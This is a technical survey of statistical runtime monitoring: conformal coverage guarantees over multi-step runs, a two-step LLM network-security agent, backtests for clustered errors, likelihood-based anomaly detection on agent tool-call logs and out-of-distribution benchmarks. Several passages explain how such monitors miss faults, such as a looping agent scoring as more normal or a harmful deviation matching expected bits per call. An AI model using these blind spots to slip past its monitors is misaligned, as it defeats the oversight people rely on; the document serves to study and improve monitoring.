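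A second experiment used eight real datasets and compared classifiers by how much unevenness each one detected. Each classifier's score was its estimate as a percentage of the largest estimate from any classifier at any sample size. LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, averaged 69%, close to the best average, 73%, from a neural network that needs a graphics processor. The clustering method used to compute the coverage gap averaged 34%, and 10.5% in the squared version. Braun and colleagues suggest LightGBM as the default.

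Based on these results, the excess-risk test is the best available measure for tabular data, but a result near zero does not prove that coverage is even, because the classifier can only use the inputs it receives. If the test records do not contain a pedestrian's age or anything related to it, no classifier will detect that the sets fail for children. For images and text, the researchers recommend a strong classifier for that kind of data but did not test any.

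### Ten steps in a row

Coverage can also be much lower over a whole run than at each step. Suppose a monitor produces ten prediction sets in a run, each with 95% coverage. If the errors are independent, all ten sets contain the true answer in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of runs. Without assuming independence, we can guarantee only 50%, because the ten 5% error rates add up when no run has more than one error. If all the errors fall in the same runs, 95% of runs have none.

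The simplest fix uses the *union bound*, the rule that the probability of at least one error is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities. To limit errors to 5% of runs, the developer divides the 5% among the ten steps and calibrates each at α = 0.005. This works however the steps depend on each other, but it makes the sets larger. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, an interval with 99.5% coverage is 43% wider than one with 95%.

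The method also needs more calibration data. The rank rule needs at least 19 calibration samples to give a usable threshold at α = 0.05, and at least 199 at α = 0.005. With only 199, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so by the Beta law about one calibration set in seven would give an error rate more than twice the intended 0.5%.

Developers can avoid dividing α by calibrating on one score per run. For prediction sets, this can be the largest score in each run, and 19 runs are then enough for a 95% guarantee on a whole run.

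*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) uses a related idea to limit missed faults. Its monitor watches software that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images, and it switches to a safe fallback when the estimate becomes unreliable. The monitor only has to raise an alarm by the moment the error first exceeds a fixed limit, so the paper takes one score, at that moment, from each calibration run with a fault. The runs are independent even though the moments within a run are not, so the usual argument about ranks applies.

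The guarantee needs more than (1/δ) − 1 runs with faults, where δ is the permitted miss rate, so at least 20 runs are needed for a 5% miss rate and 200 for 0.5%. With fewer, the monitor raises an alarm all the time. The guarantee also weakens by the *total variation distance* between calibration and use, which is the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between the two. Sinha and colleagues note that this distance has no useful limit without further assumptions. They address this by collecting the calibration runs with the same control software that will be used later, under a supervisor with access to the true position.

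### A security agent that works in two steps

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) measured coverage over whole runs for language models that analyse network attacks. In the first step, the model assigns traffic to one of five categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack. In the second, it chooses among four variants of the attack. A run counts as covered only if the prediction sets from both steps contain the true label. Li calibrated each step to a 5% error rate, so the union bound guarantees at least 90% coverage for whole runs, on average over calibration sets.

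Across six open models and two datasets, run coverage averaged 92.7%. It was between 89.4% and 91.3% on denial-of-service attacks, and between 93.4% and 96.2% on probes, in which an attacker scans a network for weaknesses. Most of the difference comes from the single steps, which failed less often on the probes. Their two error rates added up to about 6.8% on average, compared with 10.1% on the denial-of-service attacks. The rest comes from the two steps failing together more often on the probes. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and q is the share of runs in which both fail, the share of runs with at least one error is

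p₁ + p₂ − q

For one model on the probes, the two steps failed in 3.2% and 3.3% of runs, but only 4.0% of runs had at least one error, so most of the errors coincided. For another model on the denial-of-service attacks, the steps failed in 5.2% and 5.9% of runs, and 10.6% had at least one error, so few of the errors coincided. Errors on the probes coincided just as much when different models handled the two steps, so some traffic is apparently hard for any of the models.

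In Li's first version of the experiment, errors in the two steps were much more strongly correlated, averaging 0.78. The design was flawed because the label in the second step was just another name for the category in the first, so the errors coincided almost automatically. With a real second task, the average correlation fell to 0.30. Anyone who hopes to gain from overlapping errors should first check that the overlap isn't just a result of how the labels are defined.

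Developers can also count the failed runs in a separate labelled sample and calculate an upper confidence limit on the failure rate. With about 400 runs for one dataset and 109 for the other, the limit averaged 12.4%, higher than the 10% that the union bound gives without such a sample. With 3,500 and 1,376 runs, the average fell to 8.6%, although five of the twelve combinations of model and dataset still had limits of roughly 10% or more. The extra labels also give a limit that applies to the particular thresholds in use, whereas the union bound applies only to an average over calibrations.

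In runs of more than two steps, the overlap between pairs of steps no longer determines the share of runs with an error, so testers need to count whole runs. Li gives an example with three steps that each fail half the time, where each pair fails together in 27% of runs. The share of runs with an error could then be 73% or 96%. Li tested only two-step agents, so the results are not evidence about an agent that takes fifty steps.

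### Missing the truth and calling for help

An error in this sense differs from an *escalation*, in which the agent hands a case to a person. While the agent runs, the size of a set is known, but whether it contains the true label is not. A natural rule is therefore to escalate whenever a set does not contain exactly one label. A set with two labels then causes an escalation even if one of them is correct. A set with one wrong label is an error that causes no escalation, which is the dangerous case because the agent acts on the wrong label. A coverage guarantee limits how often the true label is missing, but not how many cases are escalated.

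Li did not calculate the escalation rate, but the reported set sizes suggest that most errors would lead to an escalation under the natural rule. Fewer than 0.1% of the sets had two or more labels, and nearly all the errors were empty sets. Many of these escalations would be unnecessary. When Li replaced the first step's set with the model's single best guess, run coverage rose from 92.7% to 94.3%, because the empty sets had excluded guesses that were often right. However, the best guess has no guarantee.

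### When errors come in bunches

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration data. Li also calibrated the first step on one dataset and applied it to the other. None of the 2,000 sets contained the true label, for any model in either direction, although two of the models still classified 77% to 78% of the traffic correctly in one direction. At least 96% of the sets were empty, which an operator would notice without labels. Thresholds for other language-model monitors also fail on new traffic, often in ways that are harder to notice.

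Milder changes require a statistical test on labelled cases in their original order. Banks have long needed such tests for their forecasts of daily losses. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for Verifying the Accuracy of Risk Measurement Models*, tests whether the number of errors is right. If x of T sets leave out the true answer, the observed error rate is r = x/T, and the test statistic is

LR = 2 [ x ln(r/α) + (T − x) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α)) ]

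The statistic is zero when the observed rate equals α and grows as the difference between them increases. If the true rate is α and the errors are independent, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so a larger value is evidence against the threshold.

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, adds a test of whether errors follow one another. Let a be the error rate directly after a success, b the rate directly after an error, and r the overall rate, all computed from the T − 1 pairs of successive cases. The statistic is

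LR = 2 [ ln L(a, b) − ln L(r, r) ]

where L(a, b) is the probability of the observed sequence if the chance of an error is a after a success and b after an error. The same limit of 3.84 applies.

Suppose a car makes 500 forecasts with a 95% coverage target, and 25 of the prediction sets leave out the true position. That is exactly 5%, so Kupiec's statistic is zero. But the 25 errors come in five bursts of five, perhaps whenever the car drives into low sun. The error rate is 5/474, or 1.1%, after a success and 20/25, or 80%, after an error. Christoffersen's statistic is about 118, far above the limit. This clustering matters because a planner can often recover from one bad forecast but may not recover from five in a row.

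Both tests need some care with conformal thresholds. Kupiec's test assumes the true error rate equals the target exactly, but a threshold from a finite calibration set always misses its target slightly. With 1,000 calibration cases and 10,000 test cases, the test would reject more than half of all correctly computed 95% thresholds. The beta-binomial law from the previous section accounts for the finite calibration set. Christoffersen's test compares each case only with the one before it, so it can miss errors that are concentrated in one hour but not consecutive. If each forecast covers the next five steps, neighbouring forecasts cover mostly the same period, and their errors will cluster even when nothing is wrong. Testing every fifth forecast avoids this overlap.

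### Thresholds that allow for change

Two kinds of conformal prediction try to keep their coverage when conditions change. *Robust* conformal prediction assumes that the new conditions lie within a known statistical distance of the calibration data, and it raises the threshold enough to cover the worst case within that distance. *Adaptive* conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about the data but corrects the threshold as results come in. After each step t, it changes the working error rate αₜ by the rule

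αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

where eₜ is 1 after an error and 0 after a success, and γ sets the speed. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, an error lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one error.

Summing these changes over T steps shows that the average error rate differs from α by exactly (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(γT), where αₜ₊₁ is the working rate after the last step. The working rate never falls far below zero, because at zero the set contains every possible answer and errors stop. The average error rate can therefore exceed α by at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT), which is 21/T with the values above. Over 200 steps, this bound still allows an average error rate of 20.5%, and it guarantees an excess below one percentage point only after 2,100 steps.

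*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on two simulated cars. One was a small racing car that drove through a hallway using a laser scanner, and the researchers added noise to the scanner or removed some of its 21 rays. The other raced against one opponent in training and up to five in the tests. Each monitor forecast how close the car would come to an obstacle in the next five steps, subtracted a safety margin set by conformal prediction, and raised an alarm if the result was below zero. The table shows each monitor's precision and the share of collisions it detected, both under the heaviest noise and with five opponents.

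| Monitor | What it assumes | Noise: detected / precision | Five opponents: detected / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without margin | Forecasts are accurate | 79% / 97% | 82% / 71% |
| Standard | New cases are exchangeable with the calibration data | 90% / 79% | 90% / 67% |
| Robust | The change stays within a known distance | 63% / 87% | 77% / 71% |
| Adaptive | True outcomes arrive soon | 96% / 61% | 97% / 54% |
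| Adaptive with retraining | The same, and enough new data to retrain | 98% / 79% | 98% / 59% |

The standard method's coverage, with a target of 90%, fell to 72% under the heaviest noise and to 64% with five opponents. The adaptive method stayed within its theoretical limits, but its larger margins caused more false alarms. Some of the lost precision was recovered when the forecaster was retrained on cases it had predicted badly.

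The results for the robust method are hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues attribute its low coverage to the distance between calibration and test scores, which they estimated was at least 0.14 even in familiar conditions. The method allowed for only 0.08 in the hallway and 0.03 on the race track. But it covered only 41% of cases in the familiar hallway, where the standard method covered 92%. The robust method raises the standard threshold, so it should never cover less on the same scores. The figures therefore point to a problem in the set-up or the code, and they are weak evidence against robust conformal prediction itself. The estimated distances are more informative, because they show how easily real data can exceed the distance the method allows for.

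The adaptive guarantee also does not restrict when errors occur. With five scanner rays missing, the adaptive monitor detected only 56% of collisions, the same as the standard one. One likely reason is that the car spends most of its time on straight stretches, where forecasts are easy, while the forecaster did worst at the corners. On average, good coverage on the straights can offset poor coverage at the corners. Retraining raised detection to 94% but lowered precision from 92% to 76%.

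Adaptive correction also depends on getting the true outcome quickly. For the racing car, the distance by which it cleared the wall is known within five steps. If labelling a case takes weeks, the monitor's threshold cannot be corrected until then, and many errors may get through in the meantime.

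## Comparing sequence models by likelihood, and why the better model may detect less

Adaptive correction works only if someone records the true outcome soon after each forecast, which nobody does for most of a software agent's actions. Sequence models, which flag improbable sequences, don't need such labels because they learn from logs of normal operation alone. Developers can also compare two such models without labelled faults by checking which one assigns a higher likelihood to new normal logs, but the model with the higher likelihood may be worse at detecting faults.

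### Scoring a sequence step by step

Suppose an agent has three tools (search, read and edit) and usually calls them in that order before starting again. The simplest sequence model for its logs is a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of the next call depends only on the current one. Developers estimate these probabilities by counting how often one call follows another. A *hidden Markov model* adds states that the log does not show, such as exploring a problem or fixing it. Each state has its own probabilities for the tool calls and for moving to another state. A neural network can base its prediction on the whole history.

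The chain rule of probability turns these predictions into a score for a whole sequence x₁, …, x_T:

log₂ p(x₁, …, x_T) = log₂ p(x₁) + log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log₂ p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Longer sequences get lower likelihoods because they have more steps, so researchers usually divide the base-2 log-likelihood by the number of steps, T. Reversing the sign gives the average number of bits per step. *Perplexity* is 2 raised to that number. A perplexity of 3 corresponds to guessing among three equally likely events at every step.

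With a hidden Markov model, many different paths through the hidden states could have produced the same log. Allahdadi, Morla and Cardoso (2017), in *802.11 Wireless Simulation and Anomaly Detection using HMM and UBM*, give the likelihood as a sum over all paths s₁, …, s_T:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = Σ π(s₁) b(x₁ | s₁) a(s₂ | s₁) b(x₂ | s₂) … a(s_T | s_T₋₁) b(x_T | s_T)

Here π is the probability of starting in a state, a is the probability of moving from one state to the next, and b is the probability of an observation in a given state.

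The alarm can use the likelihood of a whole sequence or of a single event. *Good Enough to Learn* (2025), which searches the logs of vehicle control units for faults, applies two rules to single events. One flags an event if its perplexity exceeds a fixed threshold. The other, the *top-k* rule, flags an event if it is not among the k events to which the model assigned the highest probabilities.

### Comparing two models fairly

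Both models have to score the same held-out sequences, because a model with more parameters nearly always fits its own training data better. The scores also need a common unit, because different language models divide text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) differently. If one model splits a log line into 20 tokens at 1 bit each, and another splits it into 10 tokens at 1.8 bits each, the first has the lower perplexity per token. But the second predicts the line better, because it uses 18 bits for the whole line instead of 20. Comparing bits per line, or per character of the original text, avoids this mistake.

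Suppose a crude model of the three-tool agent gives each tool a probability of 1/3, whatever came before. The surprisal of every call, −log₂ of its probability, is then log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. A Markov chain gives 0.9 to the usual next call and 0.05 to each of the other two, so the surprisal is 0.15 bits for a usual call and 4.32 bits for an unusual one. If 9 in 10 calls in the normal logs are usual, the Markov chain averages 0.57 bits per call. Its perplexity is 1.48, compared with 3 for the crude model.

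Some runs are harder to predict than others under any model, so it is best to compare the two models run by run. For each run i, let dᵢ be its log-likelihood under one model minus its log-likelihood under the other. With n runs, an average difference d̄ and a standard deviation s, the test statistic is

V = √n · d̄ / s

If the two models predict equally well, V falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. The economist Quang Vuong introduced this test in 1989 for *non-nested* models, where neither is a special case of the other, such as a hidden Markov model and a neural network. His version compares models on the data used to fit them. In that setting, nested models may make identical predictions, in which case s approaches zero and the bell-curve approximation fails. If the developers freeze both models and score fresh runs, the test is an ordinary paired comparison,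 and it works for nested models as long as their predictions differ. The crude model is a special case of a Markov chain, so the two are nested. On 100 normal runs of 20 calls each, the Markov chain would save 20.3 bits per run on average, with a standard deviation of 5.6, so V would be about 36.

The comparison should treat each run as one unit, since steps within a run are often related. If the correlation between differences at neighbouring steps is 0.5 and halves with each further step, treating the steps as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.7. For a single log that never ends, developers can sum the differences over blocks of about a day and treat each block as one run.

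The more similar two models are, the more data it takes to tell them apart. *Detectability of Subtle Anomalies in Dynamical Systems via Log-Likelihood Ratio* (Penacho Riveiros, Barreau and Bastianello, 2026) calculates how much is needed for industrial plants with bell-curve noise, where one model describes the healthy plant and the other a slightly worn one. Over many measurements, the summed log-likelihood ratio approximately follows a bell curve. Its mean grows in proportion to the number of measurements, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Halving the difference between the models therefore quadruples the number of measurements needed to tell them apart equally reliably. The basic formula assumes independent measurements, but the paper notes that measurements from a real plant are correlated.

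### An agent stuck in a loop

Suppose the agent gets stuck in a loop of search, read and edit. Each call is the one that usually follows the previous call, so the Markov chain rates the faulty run as more normal than ordinary work.

| Average bits per call | Normal runs | Stuck in the usual cycle | Calling edit over and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude model | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Markov chain | 0.57 | 0.15 | 4.32 |

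An alarm for improbable runs can catch this loop only if it also flags every normal run that contains an unusual call. In runs of 20 calls, 12% of normal runs contain no unusual call and tie with the loop, which gives an AUROC (the chance that a faulty run scores as more suspicious than a normal one) of 0.06. The crude model gives every run the same score, so it detects nothing and its AUROC is 0.5. On this fault, that is still better than the 0.06 of the model whose likelihood was higher by 36 standard errors. Longer runs make the problem worse because fewer normal runs tie with the loop.

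The Markov chain is excellent at detecting the agent that calls `edit` over and over. Its likelihood is higher because it predicts normal logs better, and whether that helps detection depends on whether the fault makes the log less regular or more regular.

### Undiscovered bacteria

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found this kind of failure in genetic data when testing whether a sequence model could recognize when DNA came from unfamiliar bacteria. Software that identifies bacteria from DNA can help diagnose infections, but it can identify only the species in its training data and may assign a new species to a known class with high confidence.

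They separated familiar bacteria from foreign ones by date of discovery. Ten classes discovered before 2011 were in-distribution. The researchers used sixty classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 for tuning, and another sixty, discovered after 2016, for the final test. They cut the genomes into pieces of 250 letters, a typical length for sequencing machines, and trained an LSTM (a neural network that reads a sequence in order and carries information forward) to predict each letter, A, C, G or T, from those before it. They trained it only on the ten familiar classes.

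The likelihoods of familiar and foreign DNA largely overlapped, with an AUROC of 0.626. Ren and colleagues investigated why and found that the likelihood depended heavily on the share of letters that were G or C. This share ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria, and related bacteria tend to have similar shares. A foreign piece with a high share of G and C could contain no pattern characteristic of the familiar classes and still get a higher likelihood than a familiar piece.

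Their remedy was to train a second, *background* model on the same DNA after replacing random letters with others, at a rate they tuned on the earlier foreign classes. Rates of 10% to 20% usually worked well. This damages the longer patterns but preserves much of the overall composition. The new score is the log-likelihood ratio

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p is the original model and p₀ the background model. Wherever both give a letter the same probability, its contribution is zero. What remains comes mainly from patterns that only the original model learned, and a low ratio suggests foreign DNA.

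| Score | AUROC | False-alarm rate when catching 80% of foreign DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.626 | 66.1% |
| Ratio, background model with random letters | 0.732 | 53.4% |
| Ratio, with weights also kept small in training | 0.755 | 47.4% |
| Agreement of 20 classifiers | 0.695 | 57.0% |

The ratio was nearly independent of the share of G and C, and it outperformed all nine alternatives. It still raised a false alarm on almost half of the familiar DNA. That may be tolerable here, because Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria. If 70% of the pieces are foreign, 80% of the ratio's alarms are correct, compared with 74% for plain likelihood and 70% for alarms raised at random. If only 1% were foreign, a share more typical of faults in a monitored system, fewer than 2% of the ratio's alarms would be correct.

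The ratio also tended to be worse at detecting close relatives of known bacteria. The correlation between a class's AUROC and its genetic distance from the nearest familiar class was 0.57.

The ratio would not help detect the stuck agent if developers trained the background model on normal logs with a tenth of the calls scrambled. That model would give the usual next call a probability of about 0.74. The log-likelihood ratio would average 0.28 bits per call for the loop and 0.11 for normal runs, so the loop would still look like the most normal behaviour. The ratio helps only if the background model resembles the fault. If the model gives the usual next call a probability of 0.999, each call in the loop adds about 0.15 bits of evidence for the fault. Even so, if only one run in 10,000 gets stuck, the agent would have to make about 90 usual calls in a row before the loop became the more likely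 explanation.

### House numbers and animals

Image models had shown a more extreme version of the problem a year earlier. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model then assigned a higher likelihood to images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers, than to new photographs from CIFAR-10. The house numbers took 2.389 bits per value to encode, compared with 3.464 for the photographs. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference was about 3,300 bits per image.

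The researchers found the same reversal in three types of model. In Glow, it was present throughout training, so further training made the model better at predicting photographs without making it a better detector. They link the gap partly to variance, since a model trained on more varied images can assign high likelihoods to images with little variation between pixels.

Reversing the alarm to flag images with high likelihood would not work in general, because the effect occurs in only one direction. A model trained on house numbers gives the photographs a lower likelihood, as expected, so a reversed alarm would miss them. A developer cannot know which way to set the alarm without knowing what the foreign data will look like.

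Ren and colleagues also tested their ratio on this pair of collections, using another type of model, and it raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.93. With clothing as the familiar images and handwritten digits as the foreign ones, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994. In that second test, plain likelihood mostly tracked the number of black background pixels (a correlation of 0.85), an effect the ratio largely cancels. The gain on DNA was much smaller, which suggests that the ratio works best where a simple background feature accounts for most of the problem.

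### Alarms for sequences that are too probable

A monitor can also raise an alarm when a sequence's likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) bases such a test on the *typical set*, the sequences whose bits per step are close to the model's average. The most probable sequence usually lies outside this set. In the three-tool example, a perfect cycle is the most probable run of any length, but only 0.5% of normal 50-call runs are perfect cycles. Flagging perfect cycles would therefore catch every 50-call loop with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. For 20-call runs, the rate would be 12%.

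For a batch of M inputs, the test computes

ε̂ = | (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. The researchers set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches of the same size from held-out normal data and recording how large ε̂ became. With the Glow model for photographs, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of normal batches. The batches matter because averaging reduces the natural variation between inputs, but they are a drawback for a monitor that has to judge one input at a time.

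The test fails when foreign data has the same likelihood as normal data. One model trained on images of clothing gave images of letters almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of the letters, even in batches of 25. With a different type of model trained on the same clothing images, the test flagged all of them. An agent's fault can go undetected for the same reason. Suppose one call in ten deviates from the usual order in normal logs. If a faulty agent deviates just as often, but each deviation overwrites a file it should have left alone, the bits per call are exactly as expected.

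### Why a perfect model would not settle it

These failures could be the fault of poorly trained models, and a better model might then remove them. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that it would not. They consider continuous data, for which a model gives a *density*, or probability per unit of measurement, and the density of a point depends on how the data is represented. If an invertible function f converts x into another representation, the new density is

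p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

and in several dimensions a determinant takes the place of the derivative.

The way response times are represented can change which ones a model scores as more normal, even if the server's behavior stays the same. Suppose the times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one second. If time is measured in seconds, the density at 0.01 seconds is 20 times the density at 3 seconds, so a perfect model would score the shorter response as more normal. If the model uses the logarithm of the time instead, the density at 0.01 seconds is one-fifteenth of the density at 3 seconds, and a perfect model would score the longer response as more normal.

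Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, almost any ranking of points by density can be produced by some choice of representation. They also construct a representation in which every point has the same density, so neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can find any outliers. In their view, a sound detector should give the same answer in every representation, at least with unlimited data. Likelihood ratios meet this requirement because |f′(x)| appears in both densities and cancels. However, the developer must then choose a background distribution, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like.

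The argument does not apply if anomalies are inputs the normal source could never produce, as another paper from the same period assumed. A perfect model would give such inputs a likelihood of zero, so any failure to detect them would come from flaws in the model. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this assumption for images, because even slight random noise makes any image possible. It also does not hold for the stuck agent, because a healthy agent can produce a perfect cycle by chance.

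Logs and tool calls are discrete, so renaming events leaves their probabilities unchanged, but Le Lan and Dinh point out that the way developers divide data into events does affect them. If the search tool appears in the log under ten equally common names, each search takes 3.3 more bits to encode, and a usual search goes from 0.15 to 3.47 bits. A threshold of 3 bits per event would then flag every search. Developers therefore have to test their choices of tokens, log templates and tool names as part of the detector.

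### Evidence from network and software logs

Plain likelihood can work well when faults disturb the normal pattern. Allahdadi and colleagues simulated a wireless network with 5 access points and 30 devices, then added faults such as a failed access point, an overload, radio noise and a sudden crowd of users. Under their hidden Markov model, all the faulty runs had lower log-likelihoods than the normal ones. The ranges for different faults overlapped, so the likelihood could be used to detect a fault but often not to identify it. The researchers chose which faults to simulate, and none of those faults made the network more regular than usual.

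Real logs can contain several normal patterns. Lorbeer, Deutsch and colleagues (2019), in *Anomaly Detection with HMM Gauge Likelihood Analysis*, found that a single hidden Markov model gave no usable results on long logs of this kind. They also note that anomaly detection cannot help with critical events that are frequent. They instead cut the log into short windows, fit a separate model to each, and look for windows whose models differ from the rest. On artificial data made of slightly altered repetitions of A, B, C, D, this method separated out both planted anomalies, a reversed sequence and one that repeated A twenty times. The method can detect a window that is too regular because it looks for difference rather than low probability.

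Results can also reverse between datasets. *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (Wijesinghe and Hemmati, 2023) compared four neural networks that learn only from normal logs and use variants of the top-k rule. One dataset, HDFS, is a public benchmark with 11 million log lines from a file-storage system but only 53 message types. The other came from a company's small online service and has about 170,000 lines and 142 message types. The paper reported the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

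LogBERT, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models), was by far the best on HDFS, with an F1 of 87.5%. LogAnomaly, an LSTM that also counts how often each message appears, was best on the company's logs with 70.3%, more than 12 points ahead of LogBERT. F1 also depends on the mix of test cases. If half of them are faults, a detector that flags everything gets 67%.

The first round of tests assigned logs to training and test data at random, so the models could learn from logs written after the ones they were tested on. When Wijesinghe and Hemmati trained only on earlier logs, every model's F1 fell on HDFS. One LSTM, DeepLog, caught every fault in HDFS but had an F1 of 41.5%, which implies that roughly three in four of its alarms were false. On the company's logs, F1 rose to about 77% for DeepLog and LogAnomaly but fell sharply for LogBERT.

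The company's developers identified four types of fault. Three produced long logs, averaging over 100 lines. DeepLog and LogAnomaly caught every fault of these three types, while LogBERT caught none. The fourth type produced logs averaging seven lines. LogBERT detected only some of these faults, and DeepLog and LogAnomaly again did better.

These networks and scores are now mainly of historical interest. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 on analysing logs with pretrained language models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. These models can often interpret messages whose wording has changed, which older methods handle poorly. The review still lists changing logs, rare events and scarce labelled data among the main difficulties. Testing still requires labelled faults, even with larger models.

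### Evidence from agents

Researchers have begun to fit sequence models to the logs of language-model agents. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) sorts the steps of each run into categories such as "plan" or "tool result" and counts the transitions between them to build a Markov chain. It treats the chain as usable only after checking whether the next step depends on more than the current one and whether the chain reproduces the observed time to success or failure. The paper uses the chain to estimate an agent's reliability, not to raise alarms, but a detector needs the same checks. ChainWatch uses a hidden Markov model to match tool calls to six stages of an attack, according to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026).

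Few published tests measure whether likelihood catches labelled agent faults, but results for related methods are not encouraging. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first converted each step of a run into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged these lists over the run, and applied standard outlier detectors. F1 stayed below 0.70 because averaging hid the few bad steps. Checking whether the steps fitted the user's task raised F1 to about 0.82, but this version ignored the order of the steps and did badly when the log format changed.

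*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) lists several detectors with higher scores, many of which depend on labels or other prepared material. *TraceAegis* (2025) has an F1 above 0.94 but requires labelled templates of normal behaviour for each scenario. Another detector finds up to 98% of silent failures after training on labelled examples. These scores come from different test sets and are not comparable, but they fit Le Lan and Dinh's argument that a detector needs some assumption about what faults look like.

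Labelled runs can also reveal faults that are not rare. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) divides the actions of coding agents into categories such as exploring code, generating a fix and running tests, then compares how often each sequence of four actions occurs in successful and failed runs. This comparison would reveal a sequence that is common overall but even more common in failed runs, which a likelihood alarm would miss.

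Teams that have only good runs can create faulty ones. *TrajAD* (2026) alters correct runs at some step and lets them continue from there, so the anomalies are labelled and their starting points are known. It lists endless loops and redundant actions among the faults that checks on single actions miss. A model trained for this task was better at telling the altered runs from the good ones than general-purpose language models, which had difficulty doing so.

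A detector that scores only tool-call tokens cannot compute a likelihood for a step where the agent omits a required call. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) labels each step of an agent by comparing its tool calls with a reference list. The number and order of the calls, the choice of tool and the arguments must all match, so a step with a missing call counts as an error even though it contains no tool-call tokens.

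### The test with labelled faults

A likelihood comparison can decide which model better predicts normal logs, and it does so with little data and no labels. It can also show when a model is out of date. If the three-tool agent's harmless runs used to cost 0.57 bits per call and now cost 0.9, the logs have changed and the threshold needs setting again. To choose between two detectors, developers need a further test on labelled faults:

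1. Score the same normal calibration runs with both models, and set each threshold to give the same false-alarm rate.
2. Apply both detectors to the same labelled runs, all recorded after the training data.
3. Report the miss rate separately for each type of fault. Include loops, missing calls, and usual calls with harmful arguments as well as strange sequences.
4. Count the faults that only one of the two detectors caught.

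The last count allows a paired comparison like Vuong's. Suppose detectors A and B both face 100 planted faults. A catches 12 that B misses, and B catches 3 that A misses. The other 85 faults do not help to separate them. If the detectors were equally good, each of the 15 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 3.5% of the time. The result applies to the planted mix of faults, so a team that plants only strange sequences could still choose the detector that misses every loop.

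## False alarms from out-of-distribution detectors: re-scoring a standard benchmark

Researchers who test out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors can get labelled cases with less work than planting faults or labelling past runs, by treating one public dataset as normal and another as foreign. In a typical test, they train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, and then show it new CIFAR-10 images mixed with house numbers from SVHN. The detector should flag the house numbers, and any CIFAR-10 image it flags is a false alarm.

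Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, ran about 40 methods through standard out-of-distribution detection tests. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, re-scored 18 detectors from that benchmark, using conformal prediction to allow for the limited number of normal test images. The correction was small, and mistakes in the test data can distort the results far more.

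### Two simple scores

The *maximum softmax probability* score uses only the classifier's output. Softmax, the classifier's last step, produces probabilities that add up to 1, and the score is the negative of the largest one. An image that the classifier labels "cat" with probability 0.97 scores −0.97, while an image whose most likely label has a probability of only 0.40 scores −0.40, which is higher and so more suspicious. The score fails when the classifier is confident about a foreign image, as neural networks often are.

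The *nearest-neighbour distance* uses the layer just before the output, where the network summarizes an image x as a list of numbers h(x). The score is the distance to the closest training image:

s(x) = minᵢ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖

An image unlike anything in the training data should be far from all of it, even if the classifier is confident. The developer has to store the summaries of the training images to compute this score.

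### One name for two error rates

Papers often summarize a detector by its "FPR at 95% TPR", the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. The meaning of this metric depends on which images count as positive.

Novello and colleagues count foreign images as positive, as OpenOOD v1.5 does. They set the threshold to catch 95% of foreign images and report the share of normal images that raise an alarm, which is the false-alarm rate at a 5% miss rate. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), counted normal images as positive. It set the threshold to let 95% of normal images pass and reported the share of foreign images that also passed, which is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

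These two rates can differ widely. Suppose a test has 100 normal and 100 foreign images. Ninety of the foreign images score higher than every normal one, and the other ten are spread evenly among the normal scores. To catch 95 foreign images, the threshold has to drop to the middle of the normal scores, so about 50% of normal images raise false alarms. If the threshold allows 5% false alarms, the detector misses only about 10% of the foreign images. The detector's "FPR at 95% TPR" is about 50% if foreign images count as the positive class and about 10% if normal images do. The AUROC is 0.95 under both conventions.

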